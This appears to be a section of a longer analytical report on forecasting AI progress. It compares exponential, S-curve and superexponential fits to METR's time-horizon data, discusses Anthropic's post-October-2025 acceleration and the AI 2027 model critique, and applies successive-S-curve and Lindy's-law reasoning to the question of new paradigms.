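The latest reported break concerns a single company, Anthropic. METR compared the company's progress before and after October 2025 using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also drew on internal data and interviews, and judged overall that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

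METR named two things that could have made the estimate too high. Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks, and its earlier growth was comparatively slow, which raises the ratio of recent to earlier growth. The ratio therefore also depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline, and summaries of the finding differ on this. Cotra describes the earlier period as the twelve months before October 2025, which is much shorter than the one METR used.

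The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspected that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly, and redrew the report's chart with different lines and sets of models to see which other explanations fitted. One version, which leaves out Anthropic's Sonnet models, fits well with a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster slope begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from using it, the ratio is 1.69.

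The gap between a forecast at 1.9 times the earlier pace and one at 1.63 times grows with the length of the forecast. If the earlier pace had been 15 points a year, the two forecasts would be about 8 points apart after two years. That is a threefold difference in time horizon if each doubling of the horizon still corresponds to about 5 points, as it did when the Epoch index launched. A jump raises every later point by the same amount but does not make the line steeper.

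None of these versions restores the old slope. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterward, but the internal models that METR added rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. dprkay also thought that the pace had roughly doubled by the autumn, but that it was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. dprkay acknowledged that the bend could be noise, given the large error bars. Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

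The relationship between this break and the one in 2024 affects any forecast about the whole industry. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist split the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared. OpenAI then led the field for a while, so the industry's best scores followed its line. Anthropic's slope showed no such change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead.

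Each company therefore sped up once. A forecaster might mistakenly multiply the 2024 and 2025 doublings in speed and conclude that the frontier now moves four times as fast. That would cut METR's doubling time of 196 days to 49 instead of 98. nostalgebraist suspects that the same change, large-scale training of reasoning models, reached Anthropic later. If so, the Anthropic break is weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating. METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of the current speed-up, which would make further acceleration more plausible.

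### How far the older line fell short

The breaks in the trend since 2024 have all put progress above the older line, although critics of extrapolation usually warn that a straight line will overshoot. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent pace might be faster, Cotra raised the central estimate to 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles.

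Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The 196-day line does not reach 12 hours until late July. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative. But a single model is limited evidence, and the line's value on Opus 4.6's release date, about 6.5 hours, is within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

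In METR's November 2026 update, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish week-long tasks, which is stronger evidence. If those tasks correspond to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, three doublings from Opus 4.5's, the four slopes give these dates for reaching that horizon.

| Doubling time | Date at which the line reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|
| 196 days | July 2027 |
| 131 days | December 2026 |
| 110 days | October 2026 |
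| 89 days | August 2026 |

The long-run line was at least seven months late, while the line fitted to models since 2023 was late by about a month.

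## Whether the data can tell an exponential from an S-curve

A series that rises above its old trend line can still level off later. An S-curve looks like an exponential until it gets near its limit, so a forecaster needs to know how close to the limit it must be before measurements can distinguish the two.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Well before the inflection point t₀, the logistic formula with ceiling K and growth rate r reduces to an exponential:

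$$y = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}} \approx E(t) = \left(K e^{-rt_0}\right)e^{rt}$$

Early data can fix the growth rate r and the product K·e^(−rt₀), but not the ceiling K and the inflection point t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the product unchanged. If the time horizon initially doubles every 131 days, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours and one with a ceiling of 1,600 hours begin in the same way if the second reaches its inflection point 524 days later.

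Dividing the S-curve by its matching exponential gives the size of the gap:

$$\frac{y}{E} = \frac{1}{1+E/K} = 1 - \frac{y}{K}$$

The S-curve therefore falls short of the exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling that it has reached.

| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | S-curve, as a share of the ceiling (also its shortfall) | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.14 |
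| 50% | 33% | 0.58 |
| 100% (inflection point) | 50% | 1.00 |
| 400% | 80% | 2.32 |

A single horizon estimate is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so a 9% shortfall from the exponential is far too small to detect. Even at the inflection point, where the proportional growth rate has fallen to half its initial value, the S-curve is only a factor of two below the exponential, at the edge of one model's uncertainty interval.

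In practice the gap is even harder to see, because nobody knows the matching exponential. Forecasters fit a line to the same points, so the line tilts to follow them. For example, if an S-curve with no measurement error has risen through 11.5 doublings (about as many as separate GPT-2 from o3) and has just reached its inflection point, the best straight line through its logarithms has an R² of 0.998 and passes only 44% above the last point. Reasonable ways of analysing Claude Opus 4.6's results give horizons that differ by about as much.

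Forecasters can sometimes estimate an S-curve's ceiling from information other than the plotted data. An epidemic cannot infect more people than are susceptible, and *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about forecasts of levelling off, suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet. Nobody has a comparable figure for the time horizon. METR's original paper mentioned S-curves in an appendix but set them aside on the grounds that, without any sign of levelling off, it is essentially impossible to predict when a plateau will come.

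### An S-curve through fifteen models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania argued that the series had already passed its inflection point. They fitted one S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27 (a typical miss of about 5 minutes), compared with 340 (about 18 minutes) for METR's exponential.

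Much of this advantage may come from how they measured error. Their S-curve minimises squared errors in minutes, whereas METR's line minimises squared errors in logarithms, where only ratios matter. In minutes, a 20% miss on GPT-5 (horizon 137 minutes) adds over 600 times as much to the total error as a 20% miss on the first GPT-4 (about 5 minutes). A curve could put GPT-2 at 20 seconds instead of 2 and barely increase the total. The fit therefore depends mainly on the few models with horizons of about an hour or more, and a curve with three free parameters can follow those easily.

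When both curves are fitted in the same way, the S-curve can't do worse than the exponential on the data used to fit it, because with a high enough ceiling it is practically an exponential over the whole period. Only the size of the gap could be informative, and that depends strongly on the fitting method. Ge and colleagues also tried a model made of exponentials, which they fitted to the passes and failures on individual tasks. Although this model is flexible enough to reproduce METR's curve, its squared error in minutes was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential.

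They concede most of these points. In their limitations section, they call the comparison "not fair" because the methods minimise different errors and because they judged every curve on the data used to fit it. With so few models, they saw no way to hold some back for testing. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible and present their own curve as an alternative meant to show that existing forecasts are fragile. But in the abstract they go further and say the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats this claim under the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

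### What the next models did to the ceiling

The fitted ceiling was probably a little over three hours. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which in this fit was 6 June 2025. That date falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, whose horizons tdo gives as 92 and 110 minutes, so half the ceiling was about 100 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the fit, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. Ge and colleagues did not include the model, although METR had published the estimate before their paper appeared in February 2026. The estimate by itself would not have ruled out their curve, because its 95% interval extends down to 1 hour 49 minutes.

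Opus 4.6, released that February, did rule out the ceiling. Its horizon of about 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling. The bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, and the lowest figure from METR's alternative analyses are also well above the ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists GPT-5.2 at about 5.9 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among mistaken predictions that a trend was about to level off, and shows a chart with the next model far above the fitted curve.

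These results refute the claim that the inflection point had passed by mid-2025, because growth in minutes sped up after that date, whereas an S-curve slows down after its inflection point. A later plateau is still possible, since anyone can refit the curve with a higher ceiling. Each new record rules out the ceilings below it, and continued fast growth makes ceilings just above it unlikely. If the best models now have a horizon of about 40 hours and the percentage growth rate has not yet halved, the ceiling is probably above 80 hours, but the data don't set an upper limit on it.

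Ge and colleagues were right that a good exponential fit does not establish future exponential growth, and they acknowledged that data alone cannot rule out either curve. In giving the June 2025 date, they tried to infer more than the data allows. They also proposed a more elaborate model that treats written reasoning as a second technology with its own S-curve. That model does not depend on the failed ceiling.

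### Four curves with the same past

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on LessWrong, makes the broader point more carefully. It uses item-response theory to fit the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend over time together, instead of estimating each model's time horizon first and then drawing a line through the results. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of assumed values for each unknown (the prior) and narrows that range according to how well the values explain the data.

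The post's author tried four shapes for the growth of ability. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in hours, and a quadratic curve bends upward. A power law can bend either way, but it fit the data better with an upward bend. A saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. Unlike the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, it puts the ceiling on ability, which rises with the logarithm of the horizon. The series therefore bends downward past its inflection point even on a logarithmic plot.

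All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted success rates matched the observed ones almost equally closely. But their forecasts for 50% success differed greatly.

| Shape of ability over time | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
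| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year target is a possible threshold for fully automated coding in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The dates suggest that a month here means about 720 hours, counted around the clock, rather than METR's working month of 167 hours, so the dates are better compared with one another than with METR's. The linear and quadratic forecasts are ten months apart for one-month tasks and two and a half years apart for the longer target. Each interval assumes its curve is correct, so it leaves out uncertainty about which curve to use. The intervals are also too narrow because, as the post acknowledges, the analysis treats the human times as exact.

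A METR researcher objected that the analysis left out the models from before 2023, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. When the author added them, the four scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. The older data contain a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well. That kink may be more useful to a forecaster than the small differences between the scores, because it suggests that the growth rate can change abruptly.

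The forecasts also depend on what 80% success means. It can mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length, including very hard ones that lower the average success rate. For the best AI model in the original data, the first definition gave a horizon of about 110 minutes and the second about 5, while METR's figure was 42. Statisticians who work with METR agreed that the second definition is the right one, but one of them, using a similar statistical model, had found horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ because the post counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. In the post's forecasts for month-long tasks, switching definitions moves the date by 11 to 20 months, about as much as switching between the linear and quadratic curves.

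Epoch AI's cross-validation in its study of acceleration also does not settle whether the trend is an exponential or an S-curve. The eight candidate models included a hyperbola but no S-curve, and the smooth curves could not bend downward, so the test could hardly have detected a ceiling.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

Forecasters who expect the line to bend upward have the same difficulty. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In one of its methods, the two main forecasters gave about 40% probability each to a constant doubling time and to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

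With a first doubling time T and a reduction α, n doublings take

$$T + (1-\alpha)T + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}T = \frac{T}{\alpha}\left(1-(1-\alpha)^n\right)$$

However large n becomes, this sum never exceeds T/α. The model's central values were 4.5 months for T and 10% for α, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for the horizon h after t months, from a starting value h₀, gives

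$$h(t) = \frac{h_0}{(1-t/45)^{6.6}}$$

The denominator reaches zero at 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite. With a 5% reduction, this would happen at 90 months, and with a 15% reduction, at 30 months.

In a long critique of the model published in June 2025, a computational physicist pointed out that the date when the projected horizon becomes infinite depends on neither the current horizon nor the target. With the model's central values, an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would still pass a target of a trillion years before the end of 2029. The model also puts the dates for realistic targets much closer together. One of the two forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of a month and a half, and the other chose ten years. From the model's starting value of 15 minutes, the curve reaches these targets less than eight months apart, compared with 28 months if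 the doubling time were constant.

The original model nevertheless fixed α at 10%, with no uncertainty. Its authors argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks should require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks, that progress had recently sped up, and that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. METR's original paper makes a version of the last argument. The critic replied that these arguments support some upward bend but not this particular curve, and doubted that year-long tasks need so few skills beyond those for week-long ones.

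The critic fitted two upward-bending curves, each with three parameters, to METR's time horizons to show how little the data constrain the choice of curve. The curves were almost identical over the past, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The critique also tested the model against the past. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, even for the curve labelled exponential. Run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. But one of the two forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up work on algorithms by only 3% to 30%. This mismatch is stronger evidence against the model than the infinity, because its authors could defend the infinity as a harmless feature of an approximation they use only up to a certain horizon.

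The critic also questioned the part of the model that uses an S-curve. The forecasters fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0 to predict when AIs would reach the best human score, about 1.5, on METR's research benchmark RE-Bench. They reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 changed little, but all of these are above the human score. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached it. When the critic estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit suggested that scores had already almost stopped rising. The simulations used the forecasters' own estimates of the date instead of the fitted curve.

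Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of these points but disagreed on method, and his next version gave α a range of values. He also agreed that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* curve did not represent the model's output. This matters for judging the forecast because the graph's predictions soon proved too high. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo noted that the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 later reached about 27 minutes.

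The formula itself did much better. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared, and without the extra speed-up from AI research, it gives an 80% horizon of about 78 minutes in February 2026. METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 was 63 minutes. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 70 minutes, so after ten months the superexponential and plain exponential curves still differed by far less than the measurement error.

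### The dispute over a hyperbola

The *AI 2027* formula belongs to a family of curves called hyperbolic, which reach infinity on a definite date t₁:

$$H = \frac{A}{(t_1-t)^q}$$

If growth is proportional to the current level, dH/dt = kH, the curve is an exponential. If a higher level also raises the relative growth rate, so that dH/dt = kH², the curve is a hyperbola with q = 1. Feedback from AI to AI research could work similarly, which is why people look for a hyperbola in the data.

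In 2025, a LessWrong user reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's horizons much better than an exponential and suggested that readers consider shortening their timelines. Another user checked the code and found that the hyperbola was fitted by minimising errors in hours and the exponential by minimising errors in log hours, but the post compared both in hours. The same mismatch later affected the comparison by Ge and colleagues.

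| Curve | Total squared error in hours |
|---|---|
| Exponential, fitted to logarithms | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola with q = 2, fitted to hours | 0.21 |
| Exponential, fitted to hours | 0.11 |

Fitting the exponential to hours cut its error twelvefold and put it ahead of the hyperbola. The hyperbola also did worse when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The first user accepted the correction and edited the post. In the paper by Ge and colleagues, the gap between the exponential and the S-curve is also about twelvefold, and a refit would probably close part of it, though not necessarily all.

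The user who found the mistake did not conclude that growth must stay exponential. An S-curve and a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially both looked almost the same as an exponential over the past. The reanalysis on LessWrong also tried a curve with a singularity, but METR's data hardly moved the singularity's estimated date from the one assumed in the prior.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace has revived interest in upward-bending curves. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away, and sees no clear bottleneck. But one faster period after a slower one is equally compatible with compounding acceleration and with a single increase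 in the growth rate followed by a new straight line. A forecaster needs at least one further increase in the growth rate to tell the two apart. METR cautions that much of the confidential evidence it saw has several plausible interpretations.

### What would separate the curves

A future model is evidence against the exponential only if its measured time horizon misses the line by more than the combined error of the measurement and the line. Suppose someone draws the line today using METR's doubling time of 131 days, with its interval of 107 to 161 days, and each new horizon measurement is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the two errors are independent, the threshold on the logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of their squares.

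| Result compared with the fixed line | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low enough to suggest slowing, one model | below 46% | below 37% |
| Low enough to suggest slowing, average of four models | below 61% | below 45% |
| High enough to suggest speeding up, one model | above 2.3 times | above 3.0 times |
| High enough to suggest speeding up, average of four models | above 1.7 times | above 2.5 times |
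| Where a curve with 10% shorter doublings would be | 1.2 times | 4.5 times |

An S-curve falls proportionally below the exponential by the share of its ceiling it has reached. One model measured after a year could therefore reveal a ceiling only once the series had passed 54% of it, which is beyond the inflection point. Four models with independent errors could reveal it at about 39%. Because all the models attempt the same tasks, their errors are partly shared, so the true figure for four models is between 39% and 54%. One year is too short to detect an upward bend like the one in *AI 2027*, but two years would be enough even with a single model.

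If the best models had a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, the line would reach about 280 hours a year later. A best horizon below about 130 hours in November 2027 would suggest slowing, and one above about 630 hours would suggest that growth is superexponential or that the trend has broken upward again. A value in between would not rule out any of the curves.

One low result would not show that the series is an S-curve, since growth could have dropped to a slower but constant rate. On an S-curve, the doubling time keeps getting longer. If it started at 131 days, it would be about 220 days at 40% of the ceiling, 262 days at the inflection point and 655 days at 80% of the ceiling. Several successive generations of models would have to follow that pattern to show that the series is an S-curve. If growth were superexponential, doubling times would keep shrinking instead.

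Forecasters would also have to rule out a bend caused by the test itself. If difficulty rises steeply for tasks longer than 30 hours, which Nguyen and Fithian consider possible, the time horizon would appear to plateau even if ability were improving steadily. Forecasters could help settle this by comparing the horizon with an index that does not use human completion times, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the horizon slowed while the index kept rising at its old rate, the cause would more likely be the relationship between task length and difficulty than a slowdown in ability.

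## Successive S-curves as a reason for the trend to continue

People who extend the line can accept that every AI technique will level off eventually. They expect a new technique to take over as the old one slows, so that the envelope, the curve traced by the best technique at each date, keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil's case for computing rests on this idea. In *The Singularity*, published by the online science magazine Edge, he gives the example of vacuum tubes, which manufacturers kept shrinking until they could no longer make them smaller and keep the vacuum. Transistors then replaced them.

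### Three S-curves in a row

Suppose that three techniques have ceilings of 1, 10 and 100, and reach their inflection points in years 2, 6 and 10. Each begins by growing about 4.5-fold a year. Their sum is

$$y(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{K_i}{1+e^{-1.5(t-t_i)}}$$

where K_i is the ceiling of technique i and t_i its inflection point. Because each ceiling is ten times the last, the newest technique soon dominates the sum.

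| Year | Third technique on time | Third technique four years late | No third technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 15 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 61 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 11.0 |
| 14 | 111 | 61 | 11.0 |

If the third technique arrives on time, the total grows roughly tenfold every four years until year 10. A straight line through the logarithms for years 2 to 10 has an R² of 0.995, even though none of the three techniques grows exponentially for long. The total grows more than fourfold from year 4 to year 6 and about 2.4-fold over the next two years, but errors as large as those in METR's horizon estimates would hide this difference.

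In year 6, the three columns differ by only 4%. In year 10, the first is more than five times the others. If the third technique arrives late, the total nearly plateaus, then reaches each level four years behind schedule. Without a third technique, growth ends at 11.

The slope of the envelope has a simple formula. If each technique has a ceiling R times as high as the last and arrives D years later, the doubling time is

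$$T = \frac{D\ln 2}{\ln R}$$

which is 1.2 years here. The growth rate of the individual techniques does not appear in it (as long as each grows faster than the envelope). A forecaster who measures how quickly today's models improve with today's technique therefore learns little about the long-run slope, which depends on how often new techniques arrive and how much each one adds. If the wait for a tenfold improvement lengthened from four years to six, the doubling time would lengthen from 1.2 years to 1.8.

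### Base ability times reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues use the same idea to argue that a plateau is plausible. In their model, a new technique multiplies the effect of the old one:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here h is a model's time horizon and d is its release date. The S-curve b represents base ability, which comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The S-curve r represents ability gained by training the model to reason in steps, and is zero for models without such training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning needs a strong base model.

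Their fit puts the inflection point of base ability on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. It puts the inflection point for reasoning on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. On this account, base ability slowed because further scaling had become too expensive, and rapid gains in reasoning hid the slowdown.

They also prove a theorem about a simplified case, the product of several S-curves with equal growth rates and evenly spaced inflection points. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the growth rates add. Each S-curve contributes its full growth rate while it is far below its ceiling, half at its inflection point, and almost nothing near its ceiling. If there are three components and each has a full growth rate of 1, the total rate is 3 before the first inflection point, about 2 between the first and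 second, and about 1 between the second and third, then fades to zero. Growth continues until the last component's inflection point, but slows each time a component saturates. After that point, the product is already at least a quarter of its maximum, so at most two doublings remain.

Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as continued exponential growth. But on a logarithmic plot, their formula for that phase bends downward throughout, whereas METR's series bent upward around 2024. The mismatch arises because their simplified formula drops the "1 +" in front of the reasoning term, which implies that reasoning ability has been multiplying the horizon at its full growth rate since GPT-2. In the full formula, a new component adds almost nothing at first, then causes a burst of growth, and then stops contributing.

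This makes the model as useful to people who extend the line as to those who doubt it. Suppose each new component multiplies ability by a factor that rises from 1 to 10, and one arrives every four years. Ability then grows tenfold every four years as long as components keep arriving, and levels off when they stop. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and read METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will continue. They leave it to experts in the field to estimate the chance of another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

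The dates they fitted are easier to test. Their projection stays close to METR's long-run line until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. The reasoning component can at most double after its inflection point, and base ability would be close to its ceiling by then. A line that starts from Claude Opus 4.5 and doubles every 196 days reaches about 11 hours in early July, so the projection's ceiling is probably no higher than about 25 hours. If the best models of November 2026 have a horizon of 40 hours, they have already passed that ceiling, though by less than the usual error in a single measurement. Even if models clearly passed it, the reason could be either that the fitted dates were too early or that a further component had arrived.

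### Whether technologies follow S-curves

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the S-curve among managers in 1986. He argued that a technology improves slowly while engineers master it, then quickly as money and researchers arrive, and slowly again as it nears a physical limit. In 1992 Clayton Christensen, a business scholar, checked this against the history of disk drives. Individual components did follow S-curves, but they flattened at different times in different companies, and some manufacturers got far more performance from an old component than rivals had before switching to a new one. Christensen suggested that a technology may stop improving because people, having predicted that it would mature, turned to something else. The same could happen to pretraining if AI companies shift their effort to reasoning, and the resulting plateau would be weak evidence of what pretraining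 could still deliver.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compared several curves on a larger set of technologies. For 25 technologies in six markets, they recorded the performance of each year's best commercial product on the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps. They then held out the last five years of each record and used each method to predict them. Their own method, Step And Wait, assumes that performance stays flat for a while, jumps, and stays flat again. It estimates the sizes of the jumps and the lengths of the waits from the technology's own history and the other technologies. In a second round, every method except "no change" could also use facts such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies.

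| Method | Median error, performance data only | Median error, with added facts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change from the last known value | 0.24 | – |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

When given only performance data, the S-curve predicted better than the exponential, which supports the premise that single technologies slow down. But a forecast of no improvement beat both. The waits between improvements ranged from an estimated average of 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs. An old technology could also regain the lead. Liquid-crystal displays overtook cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and retook the lead for good in 2001.

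Part of this stepwise pattern comes from how Sood and colleagues collected their data. They counted only products on sale, so laboratory work between launches looks like no progress. AI models also come out as discrete releases, but several companies release them every few months, so these gaps are much less visible at the frontier. Sood and colleagues also tested each technology separately, while the defence of extrapolation concerns the best technology at each date. The best available performance can keep improving even if every individual technology stalls from time to time.

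The evidence on the speed of progress is mixed. Technologies introduced more recently had higher growth rates, as Kurzweil would expect. But only two of the 25, fibre optics and wireless data transfer, grew about as fast as the popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months. Even magnetic storage, a standard example of exponential progress, took 28 months to double. Straight lines as steep as the one for computer chips were rare in this sample, and chips are well known partly because their trend lasted.

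### Computing and airspeed

Computing is the best example of succession because the envelope kept rising through all five technologies that Kurzweil plotted. In the early 2000s, he expected the fifth, the chip, to reach its limit in about 12 years, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. He expected massively parallel computing in three dimensions to be the sixth.

Whether a sixth paradigm has arrived depends on what counts as one. Manufacturers began selling flash memory with stacked layers of cells in 2013, and AI companies train their models on massively parallel processors. But those processors are still mostly flat chips made of transistors, so one could equally say that the fifth paradigm never ended. This vagueness protects the theory of successive paradigms from refutation, because historians who draw the boundaries after the fact can find a new paradigm wherever growth continued.

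The physicist Theodore Modis has criticised Kurzweil's use of S-curves for two decades. In *there will be no singularity extended*, Modis (2011) accepts that a new S-curve may begin where the last one leaves off, but objects that growth slows between one curve and the next. The three-curve example has only mild slowdowns because its techniques overlap. With the same growth rates but longer gaps between techniques, those slowdowns would become the lulls that Modis describes. METR's data may contain such a lull, since the time horizon on TH1.1 did not rise between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4. However, two versions of one model are weak evidence of a general lull.

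*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* argues that once an S-curve has visibly begun to fall below the exponential it first followed, it has only about a factor of ten left to grow. This agrees with the arithmetic of a single S-curve, but a successor with a higher ceiling would allow more growth.

Modis also tests the idea on history as a whole in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, which says that an exponential trend implied three "cosmic" milestones, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none of them appeared. A logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. The result depends on what counts as a milestone. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates to 2017, so counting it would put a milestone within a year of one that Modis considers missing.

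A succession of S-curves can end, as it did with airspeed records. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes these records as three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The series stopped at about 3,500 km/h, a record set by an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft in 1976. Faster technology already existed. The X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft, had flown about twice as fast in 1967, outside the category for aircraft that take off under their own power. The post attributes the stop to a lack of economic and regulatory will to go further. A new technique must therefore be worth its cost to someone, which connects the succession argument to the question of who pays for AI progress.

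Computing and airspeed are famous cases, and neither shows how often a new S-curve follows the last. Technologies that kept improving are overrepresented in the surviving records, as they are in Farmer and Lafond's cost data. Estimating the chance of another S-curve would require a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would keep improving.

### Pretraining, reasoning and AI-assisted research

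In AI, the first handover, from pretraining to reasoning, is fairly well documented. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and both METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster that year. There is less evidence that gains from pretraining had run out by then, which a strict version of the succession argument requires. Ward and colleagues measured the time horizon without written reasoning, which comes close to measuring base ability, and found that it doubled about once a year up to GPT-5.5, though their wide margin of error doesn't rule out a recent slowdown. Reasoning may therefore have added to gains from pretraining that were still continuing.

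AI-assisted research is the obvious candidate for a third component. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to it. Unlike the first two components, it would shorten the wait for new techniques of every kind. That reduces D in the formula for the envelope, and halving D halves the doubling time. The line would bend upward for as long as AI's contribution to research kept increasing.

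However, if Anthropic was only catching up on reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suspects, its acceleration is part of the second S-curve, which will saturate for Anthropic as well as everyone else.

### How large a new paradigm would need to be

Many sceptics say that large language models will never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They conclude that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm but disputes that this makes it far away. He asks how far back in the history of AI one would have to go to find a common ancestor of AGI and today's models.

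He expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one. He thinks it will probably use deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, so the missing advance would be about as big as the invention of the transformer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which could require a bigger advance.

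To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law. If the last advance of a given size came a years ago, the chance of waiting more than another x years is

$$P(\text{wait} > x) = \frac{a}{a+x}$$

The median wait is then a years, with a 25% chance of less than a/3. Alexander gives these two figures for the transformer and for deep learning. The same formula gives the other entries below. One row is for an advance as large as reasoning, which Ge and colleagues think is needed for growth to continue.

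| Size of advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 50% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 18% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 11% |

A 25% chance within three to five years is enough to support Alexander's main point, that AGI is not necessarily far off even if it needs a new paradigm. It gives much less support to extending a straight line, which requires the new technique to arrive before the old one stops producing gains. If language models stopped improving in two years and only an advance as large as the transformer could restart progress, the rule implies an 82% chance that the advance would not arrive in time.

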